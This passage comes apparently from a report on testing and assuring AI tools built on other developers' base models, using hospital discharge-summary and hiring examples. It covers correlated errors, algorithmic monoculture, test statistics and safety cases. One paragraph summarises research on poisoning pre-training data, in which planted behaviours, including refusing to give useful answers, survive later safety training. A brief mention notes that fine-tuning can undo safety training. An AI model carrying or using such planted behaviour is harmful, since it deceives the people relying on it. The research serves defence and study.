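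Fine-tuning gives a developer more influence over bias, and can either reduce it or increase it. Most earlier studies, which used older and smaller models, found that bias in the original model was a poor predictor of bias after fine-tuning. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) reports that the choice of dataset could reverse the direction of gender bias in Bengali language models. The same dataset left one base model biased toward Indian identities and another toward Bangladeshi ones. Neither the model nor the data alone predicts the result, so a developer has to test the combination.

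A good average can also hide problems in particular uses. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants on how they play online games. Many employers depend on its models, which are not language models. Under US guidance, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate can prompt scrutiny if the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which meets this standard. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions did not meet it for Black applicants. An upstream developer's overall fairness score could hide the same kind of variation between employers.

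### Training data that nobody downstream has seen

Models memorise some of their training text, and people can recover some of it from a model's outputs. A developer who adapts a model inherits whatever the base model memorised and may add to it. If a company fine-tunes a model on old discharge summaries, one patient's details could appear in another patient's letter. The company can remove names and other identifying details before training. It can also keep records in a searchable collection instead of training on them, so that the hospital can still control who sees them.

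A model's weights do not reveal what data it was trained on. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) adds that developers may give more detail about how they prepared their data without giving any more about where it came from. One consequence is that test scores may be inflated by questions that were in the training data. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) planted five copies of benchmark questions early in a training run of 25 billion tokens. Scores jumped and then gradually fell back as training continued, but they still advise checking for contamination again after the later stages of training.

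Defects can also come from combining datasets that each look sensible. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traced some models' tendency to reject true statements to training examples meant to teach them to reject false ones. Removing some of those examples, or adding examples that accepted true statements, reduced the problem while the models still rejected more than 90% of false statements. A downstream developer with the weights could add examples that accept true statements, but would first have to notice the problem.

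Tampering means deliberately placing material in the training data to change what the model does. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and altered 0.1% of the data, aiming for four different effects. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless in the usual way. Three of the four effects were still measurable afterwards. The simplest, which stopped the model from giving useful answers, survived even when they altered only 0.001% of the data.

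Later training sometimes removes planted behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), training GPT-3.5 Turbo on at least 100 examples chosen to counteract the behaviour cut its success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in a smaller open model.

Whether later training suppresses a model's defect seems to depend on whether the new data addresses it. In one experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, a model that had learned false capitals was trained for 2,048 more steps on data that left out the countries concerned. The wrong city then appeared in answers to 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true statements suppressed the error. Fine-tuning on clean discharge summaries is therefore unlikely to correct a false belief about a drug that the summaries never mention. Good tendencies can also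 persist. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that alignment instilled during pre-training held up under later fine-tuning on quiz questions and Python code.

### Outputs without explanations

Neither developer can fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer. Some models write out their reasoning before answering. McDermid and colleagues count this as a form of explanation, though they doubt it always matches what the model is doing. The reason the ranking tool gives for a score is also generated text, and it may have had little effect on the score.

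The downstream developer can look for partial evidence by removing one line from a CV, running the tool again and seeing whether the score changes. Retrieval logs and required quotations provide further evidence. This evidence helps to investigate a disputed decision, but it doesn't show how the model would treat untested cases.

### Common-mode failure

Engineers often guard against a fault in one component by adding a second that should catch it. This works only if the two components tend to fail at different times. In a common-mode failure, both fail in the same way because they share something, such as a design, a dataset or a base model.

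Suppose that patients' files contain outdated entries, such as medicines a doctor has stopped, and the discharge tool wrongly copies 1% of them into its drafts. A second AI system checks each draft and, on its own, would wrongly approve 1% of outdated entries. If the two systems fail independently, 0.01% of outdated entries (0.01 × 0.01) will get past both, or 10 in 100,000.

To allow for shared failures, record a miss as 1 and a success as 0 for each system. Both systems have the miss rate *p*. The correlation *r* between the two records is the rate at which both miss, minus *p*², divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Rearranging gives:

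rate at which both miss = p² + r · p(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.0001 + 0.00495 = 0.00505, or about 0.5%, which is roughly 50 times the value in the independent case.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Entries in 100,000 | Share of the tool's errors that the checker also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 109 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 505 | 51% |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 100% |

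The last column matters most to the hospital because a checker that catches 99% of errors in its own tests may catch only half of the errors this tool makes. Testing the checker alone would not reveal that gap.

A checker built on the same base model as the tool is likely to make many of the same errors. McDermid and colleagues consider safety arguments that use one AI system to assure another prone to common-mode failure, unless the two systems are different models with different training data. Fine-tuning the shared model or giving it a document search may not be enough, because its original limitations could still affect both systems. For example, if the base model misreads a hospital's abbreviation for "discontinued", the tool may list a discontinued medicine and the checker may approve it. Instructing the checker to be strict would not correct the misreading.

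### How often language models share errors

Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had each picked a wrong answer at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

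The 60% figure is not the *r* in the formula, because it leaves out the questions that at least one model answered correctly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* directly. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another in 1,000 examples, and Kohli compared each verdict with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

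n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 examples, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such example. The test used hard examples on which people often disagree, and each model was wrong about a third of the time, so a checker that compares a draft with a clear record might do much better.

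In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether choosing the checker from another model family helps. They showed true and false claims to 15 open-weight models and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% rather than 9.8%, and with a second type of classifier it was slightly higher.

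The formula helps to explain why. The models tested wrongly accepted about a fifth of false claims, and at that error rate two models would often be wrong together by chance. At an error rate of 1%, nearly all joint failures come from correlation, and the same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, would reduce joint failures by more than a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%. Using models from different families therefore helps an accurate tool more than the headline result suggests, though 0.27% is still 27 times the rate expected if the models failed independently.

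Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite separately, for example that a patient takes a certain medicine and that the patient does not. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. A hospital could run this test on its own records at little cost. However, the test misses cases where both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, which are the errors most likely to go unnoticed. Using ordinary software to compare the draft with the prescribing database avoids relying on the shared model, but it fails if the database is out of date.

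### The same person rejected everywhere

If every employer uses the same ranking tool, its errors can fall repeatedly on the same applicants, who may get no interviews. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gave an early formal account of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm.

*Picking on the Same Person* compared how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen by chance. Sharing a base model had more mixed effects than sharing training data. On photographs of faces, systems that started from a shared model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch. On both images and text, training only a final layer on top of the unchanged shared model produced more uniform failures than fine-tuning the whole model. Sharing a base model therefore does not guarantee shared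 failures, and the method of adaptation affects how uniform failures are.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have received none, since every firm would have chosen the same quarter. Some of this exclusion may be fair, because some CVs do not suit the job.

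The results differed in a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, so the number of people hired did not depend on how firms ranked applicants. Sharing a single model mainly changed who was hired and on what terms. The successful applicants received more offers and ended up at firms they liked better, but the firms did worse because the one model's mistakes affected every choice.

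The best evidence from actual hiring is the pymetrics study, which covers 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four. It rejected about 42% of applications overall, so if its decisions were independent, it would have rejected roughly 3% of these people for all four, though rejection rates varied between positions. Among people who applied to ten positions, it rejected 4% for all ten, which is also more than chance would predict. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections there matched what independent decisions would produce.

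They also ran about 940 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for every position. But applicants would still need to apply to about 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Besides the shared vendor, another possible cause is that the company reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant many times. Employers that all accept the same CV create a similar dependence, whatever models they use.

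Some philosophers are less worried about monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and argues that it can both increase and reduce people's control over their own prospects. The pymetrics results are evidence that monoculture does make such exclusion more likely with one vendor's software, but they do not show how large the effect would be for employers that share a language model and write their own prompts.

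### One fix for many applications

If the upstream developer of a shared model corrects a bias or a factual error, every application that uses the model through an API can benefit at once, including those of small companies that could never have found the cause. An industry that used ten different models would have to find and fix ten sets of defects. Sivakumar and colleagues and Itzhak and colleagues also suggest addressing bias in the original model, but their reason is that it tends to persist through prompting or fine-tuning.

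How easily an organisation can get a fix depends on how it obtained the model. The ranking tool could receive the fix overnight. The discharge tool runs on a downloaded copy, so its maker would have to download the new version, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result. Someone also has to notice the defect first, which is less likely if the checker has it too.

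## Testing the adapted model for its actual use

A downstream developer can't learn from the base model's documentation which of these weaknesses will matter in its product, so it has to test the adapted model for its actual use. A sound assessment starts by identifying the hazards in the setting where the model will be used and turning each one into a measurable requirement. The developer then tests the base and adapted models on the same items, the deployer tries out the whole system with its users, and someone decides whether to go ahead. In a medical application, a team that starts with a convenient benchmark instead may get a score that has no clear connection to what happens to patients.

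### Describing the setting

For the discharge-summary tool, the description covers which wards and patients the tool will serve, which notes it reads, when doctors see the draft and how long they have to check it. It also covers who receives the letter and what they do with it. Some of this isn't written down anywhere, such as the fact that junior doctors sign most letters in the last hour of a shift.

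*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) sets out a method for this step. A team gathers policies, process maps and logs, and interviews the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by it. The team turns their concerns into "constructs", properties defined clearly enough to observe. It then writes a Context Brief, a short document that lists the people involved, the decision points, the constraints, the ways the system could lead to good or bad outcomes, and the evidence still needed. For each item, the team notes whether a computer test could supply the evidence or whether someone has to watch the system in use.

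In their example, a rail operator wants software to rank applicants for safety-critical control jobs. Managers worry that staff will rely on the tool too much. The brief describes how recruiters who are short of time could come to trust the top of the list. The evidence needed is how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records the overrides. Testing the ranking model alone could not supply this evidence.

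In the hospital, a doctor might worry that colleagues will stop reading the source notes. The team could measure how often doctors open those notes before signing a draft, and how many planted errors they catch. The share of drafts signed without changes would be a poor measure on its own, because an unchanged draft may be correct.

The rail example is invented, and Holmes and colleagues say the method still needs trials in real deployments. They also warn that many organisations lack the skills for it and the internal documents it depends on are often incomplete or out of date.

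### From hazards to requirements

Earlier trials suggest which errors to look for. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot with 31 doctors, reviewers looked for accidental inclusions and omissions, hallucinations and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

A type of error is a hazard only if it can lead to harm. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot of a tool much like the hypothetical one. Doctors rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. It reported that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but omitted that the nine-day course was already complete and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent an unrelated condition. The next doctor could have misunderstood what the oral antibiotics were for. Independent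 reviewers later judged that the draft posed no risk, which shows that even trained readers can disagree about harm.

A measurable requirement specifies what counts as a failure, how often it may happen, and how the hospital will check. The figures below are illustrative.

| Hazard | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The next doctor continues a stopped medicine | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 medicine entries contradict the prescribing record without a warning | Software compares drafts with the record |
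| The family doctor misses a follow-up test | Fewer than 1 in 200 necessary follow-up actions are missing from signed letters | Two doctors list the actions from the notes before they see the letter |
| The signing doctor overlooks an error | Doctors correct at least 95% of planted errors | Trial on simulated records at a normal workload |
| The tool refuses to draft a letter after an overdose | It produces a usable draft for at least 99% of such patients | Run on past admissions |

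Omissions are the hardest failures to count because nothing on the page shows that a fact is missing. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 25 AI-written hospital summaries using software that listed ten possible omissions for each. Both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries. When a different system, based on AI judges, suggested the possible omissions for the same summaries, both confirmed one in 12 of them. In the Stanford pilot, doctors reported omissions in 25 of 100 drafts, but those were different summaries, so the figures are not directly comparable. Since the count can depend on how reviewers search, a requirement about omissions is of little use unless it also specifies the search method.

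AI judges can make checking cheaper. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) had senior doctors choose three key facts for each of 30 patients. Ten language models then voted on whether a summary included each fact. The models' majority vote agreed with a panel of seven doctors at 0.81 for one version of the summaries and 0.75 for another, on a scale that corrects for chance agreement and where 1 is perfect. A single doctor averaged 0.67 for the first version. This is good evidence that the models can do the narrow task of checking for a listed fact. The method cannot detect the omission of a fact that nobody listed, and the ten models may share errors.

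### What the upstream developer's tests can show

Upstream developers usually run three kinds of test on a base model. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs. Dangerous-capability tests check whether the model could help with dangerous tasks such as building a weapon. The people who design these tests have usually never seen how the hospital uses the model.

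A benchmark can help the downstream developer choose a base model or reject a weak one, but it doesn't show how often the finished tool will fail. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in use. Testing that looks for faults favours hard and unusual cases, as many benchmarks do.

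Zhao illustrates the difference with a classic study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of faults testers find is therefore a poor guide to how often a hospital will encounter one.

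Red-teaming can prove that a model is able to produce a harmful output, since one reproduced example is enough. A campaign that finds nothing is harder to interpret. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that its value as evidence depends on how much more often the campaign would succeed against unsafe models than safe ones. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. If it would succeed against 90% of both, an unsuccessful campaign provides no evidence of safety. Developers could estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur found that almost none report it.

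Results from dangerous-capability tests may carry over to an adapted model better than results from refusal tests. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. A small fine-tune on discharge summaries is therefore unlikely to teach the model weapons design, but it could weaken its safety training.

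### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the tool fails at a rate *p*, and the hospital runs *n* independent tests that are representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a hospital that runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, it would need about 3 million tests. If exactly one test fails, the hospital needs about 4,700 tests in total, instead of about 3,000, to support the 1 in 1,000 figure. If the developer fixes the fault and changes the tool, the new version needs a fresh set of tests, because the old results came from a different system.

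Clinical tests are often far smaller. Doctors in the Stanford pilot reported no severe harm among 100 rated drafts, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study at a London hospital group, kept nine cases for its final test. Even a perfect result on nine cases would leave room for a failure rate of about 28%. (The rule of three gives 33%, but it is only approximate for so few tests.)

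The Stanford unit discharged 384 patients during its pilot. At that pace, 3,000 discharges would take about 18 months, and 3 million would take about 1,500 years. Running the tool on old records is faster, but a person or an automated system still has to judge every draft.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more tests. Kaur calculates that if one model causes harm in 1% of tests and another in 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

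*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate some rare failure rates with less computation. In their main example, the researchers fine-tuned a model to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Running the base and fine-tuned models 2,000 times each typically produced no failures, so the researchers could not tell whether fine-tuning had helped. Measuring both failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

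Their method combines the two models' probabilities for each next token:

log p(α) = log p(base) + α × [log p(base) − log p(fine-tuned)] + a constant

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Positive values push the output further from the fine-tuned model, which makes the suppressed failure more common. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. From the token probabilities in those failures, the researchers worked out how quickly the failure rate changes with α and extrapolated back to the real models. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured reference value.

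The company behind the discharge tool could use this method because it holds the weights of both models. It would have to name the failure in advance, and the method would have to make that failure common. The estimate also applies only to the prompts tested, so the company would still need a representative set of patients.

### Why test items are seldom independent or representative

A hospital might test 3,000 medicine entries by taking ten from each of 300 patients. If the tool misreads one patient's notes, several of that patient's entries may be wrong together. The formula that converted nine models' votes into about two independent ones also applies here, with *m* items per group and a correlation of ρ between items in the same group:

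effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 entries count as about 1,580 independent ones, and a clean run supports a bound of about 1 in 530 instead of 1 in 1,000. With ρ = 0.5, the bound is about 1 in 180. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but clustering always weakens a clean result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small, so published results tend to look more precise than they are.

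Running the same item again does not add an independent test either, but it is still useful because a model may answer differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single response from Llama 3.1 8B gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 responses for about 7.5% of prompts. Failures also cluster in particular prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 82% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failures in three attempts, while a small group produced most of the failures. Because repeated runs only show how stable the tool is for one patient, testers need more patients to find the others it handles badly.

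Representative tests include each kind of case as often as it occurs in real use, a distribution Zhao calls the operational profile. The London team chose its 52 admissions to cover a range of specialties and complexity, which is sensible for finding faults but poor for estimating how often they occur. Suppose a tool fails for 4% of long stays and 0.5% of short ones. If half the test patients had long stays, the measured failure rate would be 2.25%. If only 5% of patients in actual use had long stays, the rate would be about 0.7%. A tester who knows the real proportions can oversample difficult cases and then reweight the results.

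Reweighting cannot help with cases the test leaves out. Grolleau and colleagues tested stays of 2 to 14 days, but one doctor in the later Stanford pilot found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients with long stays.

General safety benchmarks are even further from ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 for textual similarity to one another, but only 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. Hospital doctors probably do not write prompts like those in the benchmarks, though real attackers' prompts may be closer.

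### Comparing the base and adapted models

A developer can see what adaptation changed by testing the original and adapted models on the same items, with the same documents and as nearly as possible the same prompt. For example, the developer might ask each model whether a medicine belongs on a patient's discharge list, repeating the question for 1,000 patients with one medicine each.

| Type of medicine | Both right | Only base right | Only adapted right | Both wrong |
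|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued (900) | 845 | 5 | 31 | 19 |
| Stopped (100) | 70 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| All (1,000) | 915 | 25 | 35 | 25 |

The adapted model is less accurate than the base model on stopped medicines, at 74% compared with 90%, even though its overall score is slightly higher, at 95% compared with 94%. The models differ on 24 stopped medicines, and the base model is right on 20 of them. If each model were equally likely to be right when they differed, a split this uneven would occur about once in 650 comparisons. The developer should choose groups to compare, such as stopped medicines, before seeing the results, because a search through enough groups will turn up an uneven split by chance.

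The pairing also helps to locate the cause. The 25 medicines that only the base model got right point to the adaptation. The 25 that both got wrong suggest a weakness in the base model, the documents or the shared prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that a paired comparison that averages several answers to each question can detect differences several times smaller than a comparison of average scores can.

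Average scores also hid differences at a Dutch hospital, where eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which ones AI had written. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a median total score of 14 for both kinds. Yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI ones, and they rejected nine AI summaries (3.1%).

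### When a modified model behaves like a new one

Pacchiardi and colleagues use similar comparisons to judge when a model has changed so much that the EU AI Act should treat it as a new model. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published their framework as an external study, so it is not official policy.

They consider two direct measures. The first compares the capability profiles of the original and modified models, which record the level of difficulty each model can handle in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the models is the sum of the absolute differences between their levels. If the original has levels of 4, 3, 5 and 2 and the modified version has 4, 2, 5 and 3, the distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. They prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it can track how a series of small modifications adds up.

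The second measure compares individual answers to multiple-choice questions and corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both models are 90% accurate on questions with four options and give the same answer 92% of the time. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree about 81.3% of the time, because both would often be right. The corrected score is (0.92 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.57, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.92. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final answer.

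The two measures can give different results, because a model may keep the same overall abilities while getting different questions wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their wide range of tasks. Individual answers are more useful to the hospital, since a broad profile might not change when accuracy on stopped medicines falls by 16 points.

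Direct testing takes effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies for changes in behaviour, such as the cost of the modification, the computing power used, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change to the weights. They describe, but did not run, experiments in which a regulator could modify several models by varying amounts, measure how their behaviour changes, and see whether any proxy predicts those changes. They expect the relationship to depend on the training method, since low-rank fine-tuning uses less computing power than full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 examples has undone much of a model's safety training, so low cost is weak evidence of a small change in behaviour. EU guidance nevertheless relies on a compute threshold.

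They see "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which a modified model becomes a distinct one. They leave the threshold to policymakers and have no data on how many models each possible threshold would affect. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to guarantee, before fine-tuning, how far a model's behaviour can change. Because prompts and tools do not alter the underlying model, their framework would never classify the recruitment company's model as new, however much the company's prompt affected the ranking.

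### Testing the whole system with its users

Patients depend on the letter the doctor signs, so the hospital also has to test what doctors do with the draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied 100 admissions at a New York hospital system. Junior doctors had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve a summary, without being told whether a doctor or an AI tool had written it.

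The doctors edited the AI drafts less, changing 31.5% of the text on average, compared with 44.8% for the human-written ones. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions 200 times and found the AI summaries more complete but more likely to contain invented or mistaken content. The human-written version was better on that measure in 52 comparisons, the AI version was better in 19, and the two were equal in 129. Most of the differences were slight. The tool used 2023 models, and the time limits may have been too strict, but the result is a reason not to treat light editing as proof that a draft was accurate.

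The Stanford tool allows a rough comparison between benchmark results and results from a pilot. In the earlier test by Grolleau and colleagues, a version using GPT-4o included 65% of the key facts. Each patient had three key facts, so at least 35% of the summaries must have lacked one or more. In the pilot, where the tool used the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, doctors reported omissions in only 25% of drafts. They also reported inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%.

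The tool therefore looked better in use than in the test, perhaps partly because the model was newer. But the pilot doctors had no list of key facts to check the drafts against, and the drafts they rated were not a random sample. They rated 40% of the drafts they had used but only 7% of those they had not, and the unused drafts may have included the worst ones.

The pilot also measured effects on doctors that testing the model alone could not show. Doctors greatly overestimated how much time the tool saved. They believed it saved more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of at most three minutes, which was not statistically significant. Their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, though there was no comparison group.

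### Making the decision

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to set limits on the risk they will tolerate and to check those limits each time they decide whether to proceed. They also recommend recording which safeguards the organisation considered and why it chose the ones it did. The same advice suits the hospital, which knows its patients and staff best.

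The hospital also needs to compare the model's letters with those its doctors write now, because doctors' letters contain errors too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared doctors' and AI summaries for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers liked them equally, but the AI summaries scored higher for potential harm, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Both scores are low, and the AI score is for text that a doctor had not yet corrected. A hospital might accept that difference if its own trial showed that doctors catch the serious errors.

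For very rare and severe harms, no practical number of tests without a failure will be enough, so the hospital has to rely partly on other safeguards, such as an automatic comparison with the prescribing record, or limit the tool to patients whom a mistake would harm less. It can also begin with one ward, as Stanford did with a 24-bed unit.

Suppose the tool meets every requirement in the earlier table except that doctors catch 85% of planted errors instead of the required 95%. The hospital could have the software highlight every changed medicine, give doctors more time, and repeat the trial. If it instead lowered the requirement to 85% after seeing the result, the trial would no longer protect patients from a tool that had failed it.

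## Building a safety case on a model someone else made

To show why the discharge tool is safe enough to use, someone has to connect the test results to the hazards on the ward, state the conditions those results depend on and address the reasons to doubt them. Safety engineers do this in a safety case. The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil and gas, the railways and high-rise housing followed after other disasters, according to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Under this approach, a regulator sets a goal and the operator argues how it will meet that goal, because the operator knows the system best and detailed rules can lag behind the technology.

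### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "signed letters leave out fewer than 1 in 200 necessary follow-up actions". Evidence is material that supports the claim, such as a trial result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example that the patients in the trial resembled those on the ward. The context specifies which wards, staff and version of the tool the claim covers.

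It is easy to leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published safety case template that places evidence directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without an argument, a reader cannot tell whether the testers failed to produce such an attack because the model lacks the ability or because they lacked skill.

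A claim about a whole tool is too broad to test, so engineers divide this top claim into narrower ones, and divide those again until each rests on evidence. For the discharge tool, they might divide it by hazard, with one claim about medicines and another about follow-up. If the team missed a hazard, every narrower claim could be true and the top claim still false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, therefore want each division to include a separate claim that the narrower claims together guarantee the broader one. At the same point, Habli and colleagues attach a "confidence argument" that explains how the team found and reviewed its hazards.

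### Upstream and downstream safety

Developers of large models also make safety arguments, but usually about what a model can do apart from any particular use. McDermid and colleagues call this upstream safety. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines levels of capability at which a model could help someone develop a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack, and tests models for early signs of those capabilities. Downstream safety instead starts from the hazards in one setting and traces their possible causes.

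Upstream developers mostly address problems by retraining the model or filtering its inputs and outputs, while downstream engineers mostly change the design of the system around a component, for example by adding a second component that fails in different ways.

Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while in upstream tests, tens of percent of attempts to break a model's safeguards have succeeded. McDermid and colleagues point out that even a rate this high may be tolerable, depending on the use. A hospital can largely ignore it for a discharge tool, because ward doctors have little reason to trick the tool into explaining how to make explosives. The hospital must still account for the risk that the tool invents a dose, which those tests do not cover.

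McDermid and colleagues suggest connecting the two kinds of work by having upstream developers describe the general ways their models go wrong and downstream engineers work out what each would mean in their setting. Chemical engineers do something similar in hazard and operability studies, where a team considers each flow in a plant using prompts such as "omission", "commission" (something happens that should not), "too much" and "other than".

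For a discharge letter, "omission" might mean a missing follow-up test and "commission" an invented one. Reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* recorded 11 cases of invented follow-up details. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe when it was moderate, which fits "too much". Doctors in that study reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

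A summary with one such change would still be fluent and mostly accurate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) therefore recommends assessing a summary's overall quality separately from whether it preserves the clinically relevant information. McDermid and colleagues call their proposal speculative and say it needs research, so for now a hospital would have to write its own list of failures.

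### The BIG argument

McDermid and colleagues sketched a safety case with four linked parts. Two months later, Habli and colleagues developed it into the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". It is balanced because it weighs safety against other values such as privacy, integrated because the ethical and technical parts depend on each other, and grounded because it uses established safety practice.

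The ethics argument is at the top. Its main claim is that the people affected fairly share the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on their autonomy. A supporting claim is that no group bears risk without benefit. The hospital would have to take care with this supporting claim, because an error in a letter harms the patient while the doctor gets any time saved. It might show that patients also benefit, for instance because their letters reach the family doctor sooner.

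The system argument covers the whole tool in its setting, including the staff. Engineers list the hazards, derive safety requirements and give evidence for each safeguard. Habli and colleagues stress that official procedures can differ from what people do. Intensive-care nurses should have a written prescription before giving an infusion, but in an emergency a doctor may give a spoken order and write it up later. Software that relies on the prescribing record always being complete would make mistakes on such a ward.

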